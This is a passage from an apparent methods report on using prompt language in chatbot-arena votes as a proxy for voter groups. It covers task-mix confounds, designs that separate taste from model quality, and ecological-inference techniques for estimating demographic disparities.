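Avelar Menendez and colleagues did not include language, but their results show that the type of task can reverse a ranking. On complex coding prompts, Qwen-Max came second of the ten models and Grok 4 came last. On creative prompts, Grok 4 came first and Qwen-Max came ninth. A language group with many programmers would therefore tend to favour Qwen-Max, and one with many fiction writers would tend to favour Grok 4, even if the two groups had the same tastes.

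The tags may be too coarse to remove the whole effect of task mix. Jung and colleagues divided the release into 53 topics and compared the ranking within each topic with the overall ranking. The correlation was above 0.93 for questions about servers and storage, but only 0.70 for building web pages and 0.60 for data processing. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing. Most of these prompts would probably carry the same "code" tag. If Polish programmers mainly build web pages and English-speaking ones mainly run servers, standardising by that tag would leave a gap that looks like a difference in taste.

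*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) directly compares the influence of language and task. The study added up to 10,000 prompts of a chosen kind to an Arena dataset, increasing its size by about 10%. Choosing prompts by language raised some models by up to 15 places, and choosing them by task raised some by up to 14. These are the largest effects found after trying many combinations, so part of each is probably due to chance.

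### What people ask in six languages

How much the task mix can explain depends on how much tasks differ between languages. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, compared 10,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and WildChat in each of six languages (English, Chinese, French, German, Spanish and Russian). They used the language model Qwen2.5-Max to sort the prompts. The model started with five categories (greetings, writing, translation, mathematics and programming) and could add its own.

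Writing was the largest category in every language, at 30–45% of prompts. Commonsense reasoning and programming were in the top three in almost every language. Mathematics made up 3–7% of prompts. Translation made up 5–6% in every language except English, where it was absent. Wu and colleagues conclude that people use chatbots for similar purposes whatever language they write in. *Lost in Translation* (2026) also finds that many Chinese prompts in WildChat and another collection, ShareLM, ask for writing or information.

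The categories come in a similar order, but some of their shares differ considerably. Programming accounted for 17% of Russian prompts and only 6% of German ones. With two tasks, the task mix creates a gap in win rate between the languages equal to the difference in task shares times the difference in the model's win rates on the two tasks. If model A won 70% of votes on programming and 40% on everything else in both languages, its overall win rate would be 0.11 × 30 = 3.3 points higher in Russian than in German. That is too little to reverse a clear preference, but between closely matched models it equals about 23 rating points, enough to reorder the top of the pooled ranking.

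The comparison also omits Polish, so it can't resolve the example here. Wu and colleagues caution that people use both sources mainly for research, so the prompts may not reflect what the general population wants. The task mix may also have differed in the 2025 release. Jung and colleagues classified about 30% of its prompts as software and AI topics, although they defined their categories differently.

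Even if speakers of two languages had the same needs, their prompts could contain different tasks, because bilingual people choose a language to suit the subject. The students in *Beyond Bilingual* each had two five-minute conversations with a chatbot, one about university life and one about local food and culture. Most messages in both were in English, but the share in Spanish or Papiamentu/Papiamento rose from 15% in the first to 24% in the second. Some of the programming students whom Prather and colleagues studied preferred English for code because they were used to it, or because models did worse in their native language. This preference would move coding votes into the English group.

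### Expertise, dates and pairings

Voters who want the same thing may differ in how well they recognise it. Jung and colleagues examined 2,143 mathematics prompts with a definite solution, after two language models had agreed on which answers were correct. In 23% of them, one answer was right and the other wrong, and voters chose the right one only 74% of the time. They tended to make mistakes on complex formulas and precise calculations, such as taxes and discount rates.

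Suppose Polish voters picked the right answer 85% of the time and English voters 70%. A model that was usually right would have a bigger lead in Polish, even though both groups wanted correct answers. An analyst could calculate this rate for each language, but the release has only about 490 suitable votes. If a tenth of them were Polish, the margin of error for the Polish rate would be about 12 percentage points.

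Voting dates matter because the site and its models change. Khalaf and colleagues plot how the mix of languages varied from week to week. If most of a group's members voted in April, those votes could not have gone to a model added later, such as Grok 4.

When an analyst averages a model's win rate over opponents, differences in pairings can look like differences between language groups. Suppose that in both languages, model A beats a weak model, C, 80% of the time and a strong one, D, 40% of the time. If three quarters of A's Polish votes are against C and three quarters of its English votes are against D, its average win rate will be 70% in Polish and 50% in English. Comparing the languages on one pair of models removes this effect, and restricting the comparison to the same weeks removes most of the effect of dates. A Bradley-Terry model also adjusts for the strength of opponents, provided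 that a single scale fits the votes reasonably well.

### How language changes the answers

If voters prefer model A in one language but model B in Polish, model quality explains the reversal only if switching to Polish lowers the quality of A's answers more than B's. Two experiments measured how much the language of a question affects the answer.

*Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (Ying, Tang and colleagues, 2025) separates the language of a question from the country it is about. Its Dual Evaluation framework uses short questions about everyday life, such as what age children start preschool. Each question has one version about the United States and one about another country, and both versions appear in English and in the other country's language. The full set has 9,500 items in seven languages: English, Chinese, Spanish, Indonesian, Korean,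 Persian and Sundanese.

Ying and colleagues tested eight models, mostly from 2024. On average, the models scored 8.8 points higher on questions about China when asked in Chinese rather than English. For Indonesia, the local language's advantage was 15.7 points. For Iran, scores were about a point lower in Persian than in English, which the paper attributes to models with little or no Persian in their training data. On questions about the United States, the models scored highest in English. Translation errors are unlikely to explain much of this, because four researchers checked a sample of 100 translated questions and gave 97.8% full marks. Scoring might explain some of it, because the reference answers for the English versions of questions about other countries are translations, so a correct answer in different words could be marked wrong.

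The subject of a question can also change which model is better when the language stays the same. These are four of the models' scores on questions in Spanish:

| Model | Questions about Spain | Questions about the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81.0 | 82.0 |
| GPT-4o | 76.5 | 77.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.9 | 72.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.9 | 74.5 |

Llama is slightly ahead of Gemma on questions about the United States but 12 points behind on questions about Spain. Voters in Madrid and Miami could prefer different models simply because each group wants correct answers about where they live. A task tag such as "factual question" would not reveal this. The study also can't show whether the same pattern holds for Spanish speakers in general, because Spain is the only Spanish-speaking country it covers.

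Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, studied longer answers. They wrote 20 requests for advice on subjects such as health, business and education, basing them on common English prompts in WildChat and leaving out cultural references. They translated the requests into Hindi, Chinese, Swahili, Hebrew and Brazilian Portuguese, and collected ten answers to each version from each of five small and medium-sized models. Another model, Command A, scored all 6,000 answers out of five.

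Every model did best in English, and answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were consistently worse than those in English, Chinese and Portuguese. To check whether the judge was biased against Hindi, Jain and Chopra translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. The answers originally written in English still scored higher. This is good evidence that the gap for Hindi isn't just judge bias, but they don't report the same check for Swahili or Hebrew. The tiny p-values also overstate the strength of the evidence, because the significance tests treat ten answers to the same question as independent.

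Differences in model quality across languages could look like differences in voters' tastes. For example, Sarvam-m and Magistral are both adapted from Mistral Small, but Sarvam-m did comparatively well in English and Hindi, and Magistral in English, Chinese and Portuguese. If voters agreed with the judge, people writing in Hindi would tend to favour Sarvam-m and those writing in Chinese Magistral, even if they all wanted the same kind of advice.

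The content of the advice changed too. Jain and Chopra translated all the answers into English and asked a model to match each one to a culture, such as Indian, Chinese or Western. It matched most to a culture associated with the original language. The translations may have kept some clues to that language, but in a separate test of factual questions about 29 regions, Qwen3-14B's accuracy also varied with the language of the question. Adding random text to the questions did not cause comparable variation.

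The results show that Polish and English voters are probably judging different answers even when they ask the same question. No voters took part in either experiment, so the results can't show how large a gap in votes this would cause.

### Designs that separate taste from quality

The difficulty is that ordinary votes reveal only a combined effect. Let $q_{i\ell}$ be the effect of language $\ell$ on the quality of model $i$'s answers, and let $t_{i\ell}$ be the extra liking that people who write in that language have for the model's style. The language adjustment is then

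$$u_{i\ell} = q_{i\ell} + t_{i\ell}$$

and no number of ordinary votes can split the sum. Even a general preference for short answers is ambiguous. Polish voters might like brevity, or they might choose shorter answers because longer ones contain more bad Polish.

#### Translated answer pairs

One way to separate these effects is to show both groups the same answers. An experimenter collects answers that the models wrote in English and in Polish, translates each set into the other language, and asks speakers of both languages to vote. The table shows what would happen to A's win rate if the whole gap came from taste, and what would happen if it came from the answers themselves.

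| Voters | Answers | Only tastes differ | Only the answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| English speakers | Written in English | 60% | 60% |
| English speakers | Written in Polish, then translated | 60% | 40% |
| Polish speakers | Written in English, then translated | 40% | 60% |
| Polish speakers | Written in Polish | 40% | 40% |

Ordinary votes cover only the top and bottom rows, which are the same under both explanations. Distinguishing the explanations requires data for the two middle rows. Community Alignment, a preference-data project, used part of this design by surveying people in several countries using translated versions of the same answers.

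A good translator may correct clumsy Polish, so the English speakers in the second row would see differences in content but not in fluency. Translation quality also varies by language. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, translated 600 English requests for advice into 12 languages, then back into English to check the translations. Similarity to the originals averaged 0.928 on a scale where 1 means identical meaning, but ranged from 0.876 for Japanese to 0.976 for Spanish. Translation could therefore account for more of a gap between Japanese and English voters than of one between Spanish and English voters.

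Won and Hu also tested a simpler substitute, asking a model in English to answer as a native speaker of another language. The advice differed from what the same model wrote in that language. In a multiple-choice version, the "native speakers" were more likely to recommend confrontation. An experimenter therefore needs answers that the models wrote in Polish. Won and Hu add that their results describe the models and are not evidence about real language communities.

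#### Bilingual voters

Another option is to keep the voters the same and vary the language. People fluent in Polish and English choose a task, and then a coin toss decides which language they write the prompt in. Because the toss comes after they choose the task, the two groups should be alike in taste, expertise and tasks, so a difference in their votes must come from the change of language.

Each voter should use only one language, because experience with one language can affect behaviour in another. In *Mind the Gap!* (2025), people who first wrote advertisements with a Spanish-language AI assistant later relied less on an English-language one. The groups had only 16 writers each, but assigning one language per person avoids the problem with little downside.

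An 80% chance of detecting a fall in A's win rate from 55% to 45% would require about 390 votes in each language. That is feasible for a few pairs of models but not for all 1,378. Bilingual people may also be better educated than other Polish speakers, and the same person may want a more formal tone in one language than in the other. Including some translated answer pairs would help check for the second problem.

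#### Separate ratings of fluency

In the third design, Polish speakers rate the grammar and naturalness of each answer separately. The raters should not be the voters, because someone who likes an answer's content may also call it fluent. The analyst then adds the difference in fluency between the two answers to the Bradley-Terry model. If the Polish adjustments shrink, bad Polish was part of the reason for the gap. Separate accuracy ratings could be used to test for factual errors in the same way.

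AI judges would be cheaper than human raters, but they can have strong language preferences. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) gave models non-English questions and asked them to choose between answers in English and answers in the question's language. Some models almost always chose English, and others almost always chose the question's language. An experimenter should therefore check any AI judge against human raters in each language.

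### Poor service with identical tastes

Suppose these designs show that Polish and English speakers want the same things, and that model A writes worse in Polish than in English. If both groups have to use A, Polish speakers still get worse answers because of the language they write in. Their shared tastes make this disparity harder to excuse, because nobody can say that Polish speakers are getting the kind of answer they prefer.

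Users may get information for the wrong country as well as awkward prose. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) warns that models may treat the language of a question as a clue to the user's country. A Polish speaker in Britain who asks in Polish about tax could get a fluent and accurate account of the rules in Poland. People who know little about local institutions are the least likely to notice. The paper calls this a plausible risk and leaves measuring the harm to future studies.

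Many people who use other languages can't switch to English, and those who can may express themselves less fully. One student in Prather and colleagues' study could describe a problem in more detail in their native language but found that English descriptions seemed to work more accurately, a trade-off that English speakers don't face.

Even if a shortage of training text explains a model's weaker performance in some languages, the gap can still do harm, and some of it may be avoidable. *Language Matters* (2025) tested four reasoning models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They averaged 83.0% in English and 35.3% in Swahili, where random guessing would score about 25%. Making the models reason in English about the Swahili questions raised the average to 48.8%.

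Win rates would not reveal a failure that all the models share, so an analyst also needs a measure of absolute quality, such as accuracy or fluency. If one model is much better in Swahili than the rest, switching to it would help, but if all the models are poor, developers have to improve them.

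## Estimating demographic disparities from language groups

Fairness questions usually concern groups of people, such as older users or members of an ethnic minority. The LMArena release doesn't record which groups voters belong to, but an analyst might find an outside table, perhaps from a survey, that gives each group's share of the people who write in each language. Combining that table with the votes gives an estimate of the disparity between groups, but that estimate relies on an assumption that prompt language probably violates.

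### How mixed groups shrink a gap

Take two groups, A and B, which might be voters under 35 and older voters. Group A casts 80% of the votes on Polish prompts and 30% of the votes on English prompts, and group B casts the rest. Against some rival, a model wins 70% of group A's votes and 50% of group B's, whatever the language. Its win rate in each language is then

$$\text{Polish: } 0.8 \times 0.70 + 0.2 \times 0.50 = 0.66 \qquad \text{English: } 0.3 \times 0.70 + 0.7 \times 0.50 = 0.56$$

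The groups differ by 20 points, but the languages differ by only 10. In general, let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the model's win rates in the two groups, and let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be group A's shares of the votes in the two languages. Then the gap between the languages is

$$p_1 - p_2 = (a_1 - a_2)(g_A - g_B)$$

Here the difference in shares is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the gap between the languages is half the gap between the groups. The two gaps are equal only if each language is used by just one group. If group A casts the same share of the votes in both languages, there is no gap between the languages, however strongly the groups disagree. Gender may be close to this case, since there is no obvious reason for men's share of the votes to differ much between Polish and English.

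An analyst who knows the shares can divide the 10-point gap by 0.5 to recover the 20 points. With more languages, the analyst plots each language's win rate against group A's share, fits a straight line and reads off its values at shares of 0% and 100%. Statisticians call this method *ecological regression*, and they call the wider problem of learning about individuals from group averages *ecological inference*.

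Dividing by the difference in shares also magnifies random error. Khalaf and colleagues' data average 19 Polish and 103 English votes per pair of models, so the gap between the two languages on one pair has a standard error of about 12 points. Dividing by 0.5 raises it to 25 points, and dividing by 0.05 would raise it to 250. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (Kuriwaki and McCartan, 2026) describes the same problem with estimates of the gender gap in elections, where almost every district is about half women.

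### When language affects the vote directly

The formula assumes that win rates differ between languages only because the mix of users differs. But models give different answers in different languages, so the same person might prefer one model in Polish and another in English. Each of the three sets of win rates in the table produces 66% in Polish and 56% in English. The last column assumes equal numbers of votes in the two languages.

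| What affects the vote | Group A, Polish | Group B, Polish | Group A, English | Group B, English | Overall gap, A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the group | 70% | 50% | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Only the language | 66% | 66% | 56% | 56% | 5 points |
| Both, in opposite directions | 62% | 82% | 42% | 62% | −10 points |

Ecological regression gives 20 points in every row. In the middle row, the groups vote identically within each language, and the whole gap between languages exists because the model does better in Polish. Group A still has a 5-point advantage overall because it writes more in Polish, so the groups receive unequal service even though their tastes don't differ. In the bottom row, group B likes the model more than group A does in both languages, so the regression gets even the direction wrong.

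Kuriwaki and McCartan give a real example of this reversal from the 1968 US presidential election, in which the segregationist George Wallace ran. In North Carolina, Wallace did better in counties with more Black residents, so a regression line would suggest that Black voters were more likely to choose him. But in a survey covering the former Confederate states, only 0.3% of Black respondents who had voted said they had voted for Wallace. White voters supported him more strongly in counties with more Black residents.

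Kuriwaki and McCartan show that ecological regression works if each group's preferences are unrelated to its share of the population from place to place. If they are related, the analyst can try to adjust for whatever links them. When languages take the place of locations, the obvious factor to adjust for is how well each model writes in each language. The regression then needs a separate coefficient for that factor in each group, which brings the total to four for two groups. Khalaf and colleagues kept only four languages, so the regression would fit their win rates perfectly and leave no data to test it. More languages would help, but most of the others in the release have very few votes.

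The methods can mislead even with plenty of data. Kuriwaki and McCartan tested several on voting data with known answers, and all tended to overestimate differences between racial groups. One reason was that Black voters in mostly Black neighbourhoods disproportionately influenced the estimates for all Black voters. People who write in their group's main language could similarly skew the estimates for their whole group.

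### What the shares alone can prove

An analyst can avoid assumptions about why people vote as they do by calculating a range for each group's win rate instead of a single estimate. If, for example, group A cast 80 of 100 votes on Polish prompts and group B cast the other 20, the model might have won 66 votes in total. If it won all 20 of group B's votes, it won 46 of group A's 80, or 57.5%. If it won none of group B's votes, it won 66 of group A's 80, or 82.5%. Group A's win rate in Polish must therefore lie between those two figures. Group B's could be anything from 0% to 100%, because the model could have won all or none of its votes.

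For a language with win rate $p$ in which group A casts a share $a$ of the votes, the range is

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{p-(1-a)}{a}\right) \;\le\; g_A \;\le\; \min\left(1,\ \frac{p}{a}\right)$$

In English, the same formula allows any win rate for group A and anything from 37% to 80% for group B. When the two languages are combined, again with equal numbers of votes, the overall gap between the groups could be anywhere from −43 to +58 points, so the data don't show which group likes the model more.

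The range is narrow only for a group that casts nearly all the votes in a language. If group A cast 95% of the Polish votes, its win rate would have to be between 64% and 69%. Country of residence is therefore the most promising attribute, at least for languages written mostly in one country, which Spanish is not. If people in Spain cast 61% of the Spanish votes, as in the earlier reweighting example, and the Spanish win rate were 58%, their own win rate could be anywhere between 31% and 95%.

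#### Why more votes don't help

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, prove that this uncertainty does not depend on sample size. They consider an analyst with two datasets. One contains outcomes and a proxy but no group labels, like the LMArena votes with their language labels. The other contains group labels and the same proxy but no outcomes, like a survey of who writes in each language. The analyst cannot match individuals across the two datasets.

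Even unlimited data of both kinds can't determine the gap between two groups unless, in every language, either all the voters belong to one group or all the votes go the same way. If we assume that group and vote are unrelated within each language, as in the middle row of the table, the two datasets determine the gap exactly. Kallus and colleagues consider that assumption too strong for most uses and recommend reporting the full range of gaps that fit the data. The width of that range depends on the proxy. In their study of mortgage lending, location and income left a wide range of possible racial gaps, but in a study of doses of the blood thinner warfarin, genetic data predicted race well enough to leave a narrow one.

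The outside data can have a different mixture of languages from the preference data, so a survey could recruit equal numbers of Polish and English speakers. But within each language, the groups must have the same shares in both datasets. The survey therefore has to describe the people who write to the comparison site in Polish, and a census of Polish speakers would not be a substitute. The shares must also be shares of votes rather than voters. If group A makes up 80% of the site's Polish-language voters but casts only 70% of their votes, the range for its win rate should be calculated from the 70%, which gives 51% to 94%. The release contains the votes and the languages but none of these shares.

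A more detailed table can narrow the range considerably. Suppose 200 Polish votes divide evenly between coding and other tasks:

| Polish votes | Group A | Group B | Won by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 on coding | 95 | 5 | 42 |
| 100 on other tasks | 65 | 35 | 90 |
| All 200 | 160 | 40 | 132 |

The bottom row has the same 80% share and 66% win rate as before, and those two figures alone give the same ranges. But the model won 90 of the votes on other tasks, and group A cast 65 votes on those tasks. At least 25 of the wins must therefore have come from group B, which puts its win rate at 62.5% or more and narrows group A's range to between 57.5% and 67%. The release already has task tags, but this calculation also needs a survey that asks people who they are and what they use chatbots for in each language.

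#### Recent work on combining data

Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Internal Data*, tested a similar approach on 25,000 simulated cases. They generated many possible populations that fitted two incomplete tables and calculated the disparity in each. The range of disparities always contained the true value, including when they had distorted the tables so that the two no longer matched.

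They also suggest using the average over all the possible populations as a single estimate. In their simulation, this estimate was almost exactly right on average, but individual errors had a standard deviation of 15 points. The accuracy on average may not hold for real voters, because the simulation drew the true populations at random and real voters might differ from a random population in a consistent direction. The simulated outcomes also came from a classifier whose behaviour the researchers knew for every combination of inputs, and nobody has equivalent knowledge of human votes.

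Making a model do equally well in every language does not remove the need to measure disparities between groups. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that outcomes can be unrelated to each person's most likely group and still differ between the true groups. For example, a model could win 60% of the votes in both Polish and English, while winning 65% of group A's votes and 40% of group B's in Polish, and 74% and 54% in English.

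Equalising across proxy groups may still reduce the worst possible outcome. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) shows this for the related problem of making a model's predictions accurate within each unobserved group. Adjusting the predictions to be accurate for the proxy groups lowers an upper limit on the error for the real groups. A Bradley-Terry ranking also predicts votes, so an analyst could try the same adjustment on those predictions.

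### Guessing each voter's group

Companies and regulators usually want a single number for a disparity, and they often get it by guessing which group each person belongs to. American lenders generally can't ask applicants for credit cards or car loans about their race, so regulators have estimated it from surnames and addresses, including in a case that cost a car-loan company $98 million. These estimates are probabilities, and *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) analysed two ways of using them to estimate a disparity.

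The *thresholded estimator* assigns each person to a group if their probability of belonging to it exceeds a cut-off, and drops everyone else. With a cut-off of 50%, every Polish vote in the example goes to group A and every English vote to group B, so the estimated gap is the 10-point gap between the languages. With a cut-off of 75%, the English votes are dropped because group B casts only 70% of them. This leaves no votes for group B, so the gap can't be estimated.

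The *weighted estimator* drops nobody. Each vote counts towards both groups in proportion to the probabilities, so a Polish vote counts 0.8 towards group A and 0.2 towards group B. With equal numbers of votes in each language, this gives

$$\hat g_A = \frac{0.8 \times 0.66 + 0.3 \times 0.56}{0.8 + 0.3} = 0.633 \qquad \hat g_B = \frac{0.2 \times 0.66 + 0.7 \times 0.56}{0.2 + 0.7} = 0.582$$

and a gap of 5 points.

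Thresholding can overestimate or underestimate a disparity. Chen and colleagues imagine a bank that approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood, where 70 of 100 applicants are from the advantaged group, and nobody in a poor neighbourhood, where 30 of 100 are. The true gap in approval rates is 40 points, but thresholding counts everyone in the rich neighbourhood as advantaged and everyone in the poor one as disadvantaged, so the estimated gap is 100 points.

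The weighted estimator has only one source of bias. If $Y$ is 1 when the model wins and 0 when it loses, then with enough data

$$\hat g_A - g_A \;\to\; -\,\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Cov}(\mathbf{1}\{\text{voter in A}\},\, Y \mid \text{language})\right]}{\Pr(\text{voter in A})}$$

The covariance is positive when group A likes the model more than group B does within the same language. The estimator does not account for such differences, so it underestimates group A's win rate, overestimates group B's, and makes the gap too small. The estimate is exact if the groups vote alike within every language.

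Chen and colleagues tested thresholding and weighting on about 17 million US mortgage applications, using only location as the proxy for race and checking the results against applicants' recorded race. Thresholding overestimated the gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and weighting underestimated them. Raising the thresholding cut-off from 50% to 90% increased the share of unclassified applicants from 6.5% to 63% and made the overestimate larger.

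The overestimate arose mainly because Black and Hispanic applicants had lower approval rates in neighbourhoods where their group was most concentrated than elsewhere. Language groups could have the same problem. Thresholding would count only people who write in Hindi as Indian, but most of the Hindi speakers in *RealityTest* used English with AI, and they may well prefer different models from those who write in Hindi.

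Both estimators need only the probability that a user of each language belongs to each group, so the outside table would be enough to calculate them. The release isn't enough to determine how far off the estimates are, because the error depends on how the groups differ within a language.

#### Using the errors as limits

The weighted estimate of 5 points and the regression estimate of 20 match two rows of the earlier table: the one where only language matters and the one where only the group does. Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues (2025), in *Monotone Ecological Inference*, prove that the true gap lies between these two estimates if two differences have the same sign:

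- the difference between the groups within a language;
- the difference, within a group, between votes in languages where group A is common and votes in languages where it is rare.

They call this condition *contextual reinforcement*. It narrows the range in the example to between 5 and 20 points, from between −43 and 58. It also rules out the table's bottom row, where the true gap is −10.

Elzayn and colleagues applied the method to Covid-19 vaccination in American counties. They estimated vaccination rates of 61–81% for Democrats and 33–56% for Republicans, and the range for the gap between the parties was about 67% narrower than without the assumption. They had good reason to expect reinforcement, because people who distrust vaccines tend to elect local officials who do little to promote vaccination. They also checked the signs on about a million individual health records.

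The case for prompt language is weaker. A company that trains heavily on Polish text might produce a model that writes good Polish and also suits the tastes of people who mostly write in Polish, so the two effects would reinforce each other. But a model could just as easily suit those people's tastes and write poor Polish. An analyst would need some votes with known demographics to check. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (Elzayn, Black and colleagues, 2023) uses a small labelled sample for this kind of check, and in tests on voter data its ranges for the disparity were up to 5.5 times narrower than those from earlier methods. The LMArena release has no votes with demographic labels.

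Labelled votes would also improve the guesses about users' groups. In *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved*, Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues (2024) add the outcome to the information used to guess someone's race. For votes, this would mean estimating group A's share separately among the Polish votes that the model won and those it lost. On real mortgage and voter data, their disparity estimates were substantially more accurate than those from the usual proxy.

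#### A proxy that doesn't affect the outcome

*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) instead assumes that, among people of the same race who live in the same place, surname does not help predict the outcome. In North Carolina's voter records, the true gap between Black and White voters in Democratic registration was 54.6 points. The weighted estimator put it at 24.1 points, and the paper's method put it at 48.5.

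Prompt language is a poor substitute for a surname here because it is part of the model's input and affects the language of the answer. The language setting of a voter's browser, which LMArena may already collect, might work better because it doesn't have to be passed to the model. Among votes on English prompts, a browser set to Polish would suggest that the voter speaks Polish, without changing the language of the answers. Only LMArena could try this approach, and its analysts would still have to adjust for differences in what these voters ask about.

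### Correcting with three weak proxies

Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022) argue in *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* that analysts can measure disparities accurately without an outside table, even if they can't reliably guess anyone's group. They favour inaccurate proxies because these reveal less about each person.

They first show how misleading a single proxy can be. If the proxy affects the outcome only through the group, the error in the estimated gap is at most

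$$|g_A - g_B| \times \left[\Pr(\text{B} \mid \text{labelled A}) + \Pr(\text{A} \mid \text{labelled B})\right]$$

In the first example, 20% of the votes labelled A and 30% of those labelled B are mislabelled. These rates sum to 0.5 and the true gap is 20 points, so the limit is 20 × 0.5 = 10 points, which is exactly how much the proxy understates the gap. The limit grows with the true gap, so a proxy is least reliable when the disparity is large.

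Their correction estimates the error rates of three proxies from how often the proxies agree. Suppose the groups are equal in size, and each proxy is right 70% of the time in both groups. If the proxies make mistakes independently, two of them agree when both are right (49%) or both are wrong (9%), which is 58% of the time. An analyst who sees 58% agreement can infer the 70% accuracy without knowing anyone's group. In practice, the group sizes are also unknown, and a proxy may make more mistakes in one group than in the other. The analyst then has three unknowns, the relative size of the groups and the error rate in each, and needs a third proxy to have enough equations. Once the analyst has the error rates, they can correct for the dilution.

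Zhu and colleagues tested this on COMPAS, a dataset on whether American defendants reoffended. They used three programs that predict race from names, with an average accuracy of 69%. Across seven prediction models, the uncorrected estimates differed from the true racial gap by 41–51% of its size. The correction reduced this error to 11–31%.

Those results are for a simplified version, which assumes that the proxies make the same mistakes whatever the outcome. For votes, this means assuming that language affects the vote only through the group, which isn't safe here. A more general version drops this assumption but did less well on COMPAS, with errors of 15–45%, and for two of the seven models it was slightly worse than no correction. Zhu and colleagues got better results from the general version on a set of face photographs, but they had generated the extra proxies themselves to meet the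 method's requirements.

The LMArena release doesn't contain three suitable proxies. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a voter lives in Poland, and uses the prompt's language, time of day and subject as proxies. The method requires these to be independent among people who live in Poland, and also among people who don't. But somebody in Warsaw may write about software in English during office hours and about recipes in Polish in the evening, which links all three. If two proxies tend to make the same mistakes, they agree more often than independent ones would, so the method overestimates their accuracy and corrects too little. The formal result also requires the proxies to have the same error rates, which is unlikely for prompt language and time of day. The method is more useful to a site operator, who could add a voter's approximate location or browser settings, though these may be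 linked as well.

### Working with an outside table

An analyst who has a table of demographic shares by language can proceed as follows.

1. **Decide which gap to estimate.** A claim about service concerns the overall gap, which includes any advantage a group gets from writing in a language that the model handles well. A claim about taste concerns the gap between groups within the same language.
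2. **Check whom the table describes.** It should cover people who use the comparison site, or at least chatbots, in each language, and it should count votes. If it counts people, the analyst should try a range of shares to allow for some groups voting more often.
3. **Calculate the assumption-free range.** This means applying the formula to each language, divided by task if the table allows, and then combining the results. The shares have errors of their own. In a survey of 142 people, a share of 80% has a margin of error of about 7 points, which widens group A's range in Polish from 57.5–82.5% to roughly 53–90%.
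4. **Add the weighted and regression estimates.** They are the two ends of a range only if contextual reinforcement is plausible, so the analyst should explain why it would hold for these groups and languages. The thresholded estimate adds little, since with two languages it is either the gap between them or nothing.
5. **Find out how large a direct language effect would change the conclusion.** *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) recommends this kind of sensitivity analysis as a routine part of ecological inference. If writing in Polish raises the model's win rate by $\lambda$ points in both groups, the gap between the groups within each language is $(10 - \lambda)/0.5$. An effect of 5 points halves the estimate from 20 to 10, one of 10 points removes it, and anything larger reverses it. An experiment that randomly assigns bilingual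 voters to a language could show which of these is realistic.
6. **Account for random error in both sources.** The analyst can resample whole sessions of votes and survey respondents together, and repeat every calculation on each new sample. If the assumption-free range still includes zero, the direction of the disparity depends on the assumptions, and the analyst should name them alongside the estimate.

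## Checking the proxy against data with known demographics

The LMArena release can't be used to check how well language groups stand in for groups of people, because it doesn't record who voted. Other datasets identify voters or record their demographics. An analyst can use them to measure how much people within a language group differ, and to test estimates made from language groups against the true figures.

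### Age groups among English speakers

HUMAINE is a ranking run by the research platform Prolific. Petrova and colleagues paid 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models. Each participant chose a topic and typed messages that went to two unnamed models at once. After at least three turns, the participant picked an overall winner or a tie, then judged the models on reasoning, communication style, flow of conversation, and trust and safety. This produced 119,890 judgments.

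The recruits came from 22 strata:

| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 18–34, 35–54, 55 and over | 18–34, 35–54, 55 and over |
| Ethnicity | White, African American, Hispanic, Asian | White, Black, Asian, other |
| Politics | Democrat, Republican, Independent | Conservative, Labour, Liberal Democrat, Green, Reform UK |

One person can belong to three strata, so Petrova and colleagues used their hierarchical model to separate the effects of age, ethnicity and politics, and weighted the overall results to match census figures. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models.

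To measure disagreement, they took the distance between a model's rank in each group and its overall rank, and averaged these distances. The average shift was 2.8 places across age groups, 1.5 across political groups and 1.3 across ethnic groups. Their main example is Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral:

| Age | Rank in the United States | Rank in the United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
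| 18–34 | 1st | 2nd |
| 55 and over | 5th | 10th |

The largest drop, from 1st among young Americans to 10th among older Britons, overstates the effect of age because the two groups also differ in country. The drop between younger and older people is four places within the US and eight within the UK.

Petrova and colleagues don't state what language the participants used. But they recruited only in the US and the UK and mention other languages as a future extension, so nearly all the conversations were presumably in English. A language detector would put almost everyone in one group, and that group's ranking would depend on who happened to vote. Magistral would tend to rank near the top on a site with mostly young visitors, but not on one with older visitors. A table of ages by language wouldn't help, because with only one language there are no differences in age shares to compare.

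HUMAINE's overall ranking differs from LMArena's even more than HUMAINE's rankings differ between age groups. Magistral was just behind the top two in HUMAINE's overall ranking, but a Magistral model came last in the pooled LMArena ranking that Moondra and colleagues fitted. Prompt language can explain little of this difference because English dominates both collections. The tasks may explain more, since 71.5% of HUMAINE conversations sought information and only 2.4% sought technical help, while about 30% of LMArena prompts concerned software and AI. HUMAINE's participants also held longer conversations and were recruited and paid, while LMArena's voters are volunteers.

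Khalaf and colleagues tested their mixtures of models on HUMAINE with participants grouped by ethnicity, the attribute with the smallest average shift. Grouping by age would probably have been a harder test.

### How much of the shift is noise

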